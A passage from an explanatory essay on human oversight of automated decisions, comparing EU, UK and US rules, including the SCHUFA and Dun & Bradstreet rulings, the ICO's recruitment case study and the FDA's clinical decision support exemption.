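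The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is written for the EU's own institutions, which are subject to a parallel data protection regulation. It covers confidence scores, the reasoning behind each decision, realistic workloads, and the authority to halt a system without fear of reprisal, but it has no item on whether the operator can see the input values. The closest item recommends that the interface mask sensitive data not strictly necessary for the review. This protects privacy, but someone has to decide in advance which data a reviewer will need. If a designer masked a patient's test dates because they seemed irrelevant, the pharmacist would see the confidence score but not the date showing that it was calculated from an old result.

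The checklist is for self-assessment and does not establish legal compliance. In its earlier paper on oversight, the EDPS also proposed that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should presume the system is automated and design their safeguards to match.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the EU took a similar approach in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that the score can count as an automated decision even when a bank employee has real power to decide otherwise.

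The ruling makes the score's influence decisive, whereas the guidelines focus on the reviewer's authority and the data she considers. In practice, the two are connected, because an officer who sees only a score for an applicant can hardly avoid drawing strongly on it. Her ability to override the score would probably make no difference to the legal result. An officer who sees the same score but also reads the applicant's bank statements before deciding is in a better position.

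It will not always be easy to tell how strongly a lender draws on a score. If a bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores, its officers may be deferring to the score, or reading each file and agreeing with the score.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. They also think that SCHUFA's system is unlikely to count as AI under the Act. If so, data protection law could restrict a simple credit score that the AI Act does not cover.

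The second ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025, dealt with explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

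An explanation of this kind comes close to identifying the decisive inputs. Suppose the company tells the customer that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If she has never missed a payment, she now knows the record is wrong, but a loan officer reading the same sentence might not. The explanation covers only the data the system used, however, so it would not tell her that the system had no record of her new job.

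This right belongs to the person affected, not the operator. Companies that prepare such explanations could easily show them to their staff, but the ruling does not require it. The details of the right are not yet settled. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes draft Dutch guidance from April 2026 on the content, timing and presentation of explanations for fully automated decisions.

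An applicant rejected by a machine alone has a clear right to an explanation of the procedure. But if the company adds meaningful human review, the decision falls outside Article 22, and the applicant's protection depends much more on what the reviewer can see.

### Recruiters who only glanced at the red scores

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, the human must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who merely applies the system's output is not meaningfully involved.

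Most of the employers the ICO examined thought they were using decision support. Their hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose whom to take forward. The evidence indicated that, in practice, the employers were making solely automated decisions, often because managers were unlikely to look at candidates with low scores.

In one case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open the candidate's answers. She has been trained to review everyone. She concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated. The manager could have read their answers and overruled the ratings, but she did neither.

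Workload makes this behaviour tempting. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications, of which the tool rates 50 green, 100 amber and 350 red, and a proper review of each takes six minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours, while reviewing the greens and half the ambers would take 10. If the tool is wrong about 4% of the reds, the shortcut will exclude 14 suitable people without a review, and nobody will notice because the employer never sees how they would have performed.

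The ICO also describes a process that passes, in which a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, has other material such as CVs, and then decides whom to progress. The recruiter has some of the tool's inputs as well as independent information. The ICO does not require an explanation of how the tool calculated the score, so its example is close to the view that operators can correct a system whose workings they cannot see, as long as they know enough about each case and take the time to use that knowledge.

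Classifying the decisions as automated does not make them unlawful. Employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement for every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. Offering this choice is sensible because a candidate may be better off with an openly automated decision that she can challenge than with a reviewer who clicks "reject" 350 times without meaningful involvement.

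### Clinical software that doctors can check

In the United States, a rule about medical software comes closest to requiring access to the basis of a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
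- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables them to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on those recommendations.

The last condition links how much the clinician should depend on the software to what she can see. If she cannot check the software's reasoning, the law treats her as relying on it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software.

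The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, published in 2022 and revised in January 2026, recommends that developers identify the inputs the software needs and the quality those data must have. Developers should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how they validated it. The software should show the clinician relevant information about the particular patient, including anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the input data.

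The recommendation about missing and corrupted data addresses hidden inputs directly. If the hospital's dosing software followed it, the pharmacist should see the kidney result the dose depends on, or a warning if there was no result. But like any missing-data flag, the warning could fail to catch an out-of-date result or a false zero.

The FDA also considers whether a clinician has time to review what the software shows. Under the 2022 version of its guidance, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm counted as a device, even if it displayed more information.

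The 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's position on single recommendations. The agency had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Clinicians may therefore see more command displays from unregulated software. They should still be able to review the basis of each command, but a suggested answer can keep people from noticing a better one, as happened with the helicopter pilots even though they could see the whole map.

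Software that fails the test is not banned, but its developer may have to obtain FDA clearance or approval. The focus then moves from what the clinician can check to whether the product works. That seems a reasonable exchange, but it exists only in medicine. The exemption does not cover Allegheny's screening tool or an American bank's credit score.

### Whether a bare score with an override button would pass

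The benefits officer with a score of 0.5 and two buttons would fare differently under each set of rules. For the American test, the table imagines a clinician with the same kind of screen:

| Rule | What it mainly demands | Bare score with an override button |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling, 2014–2019 | Override power | Passes |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Override power, ability to interpret the output and detect malfunctions | Probably fails, unless instructions and training make up for the screen |
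| Article 22 GDPR | Authority, competence and consideration of all relevant data | Probably an automated decision, lawful only under an exception |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Real influence over each decision | Automated if she merely applies the score, and then subject to safeguards |
| US clinical software exemption | Ability to review the basis of each recommendation | Fails, so the software is regulated as a device |

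The answers for the AI Act and the GDPR are predictions because the AI Act's duties do not yet apply and the Court of Justice has not ruled on a screen like this one.

Whether the officer's involvement is meaningful under UK law depends largely on what information she has besides the screen. If she also reads the claimant's file and speaks to the claimant, her involvement could well be meaningful. Allegheny's screeners, who had the call and the county's records, would have had a good case that theirs was. Under the American test, such information might not help the developer, because the software itself must enable the clinician to review the basis of its recommendation.

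An on-screen explanation would improve the officer's position under the AI Act but, as with the dosing software, would not by itself show her that an input was wrong.

A regulator cannot tell whether officers really check from a record of what they opened alone. The EDPS checklist and earlier ICO guidance both suggest planting errors to see whether operators catch them, but neither requires this.
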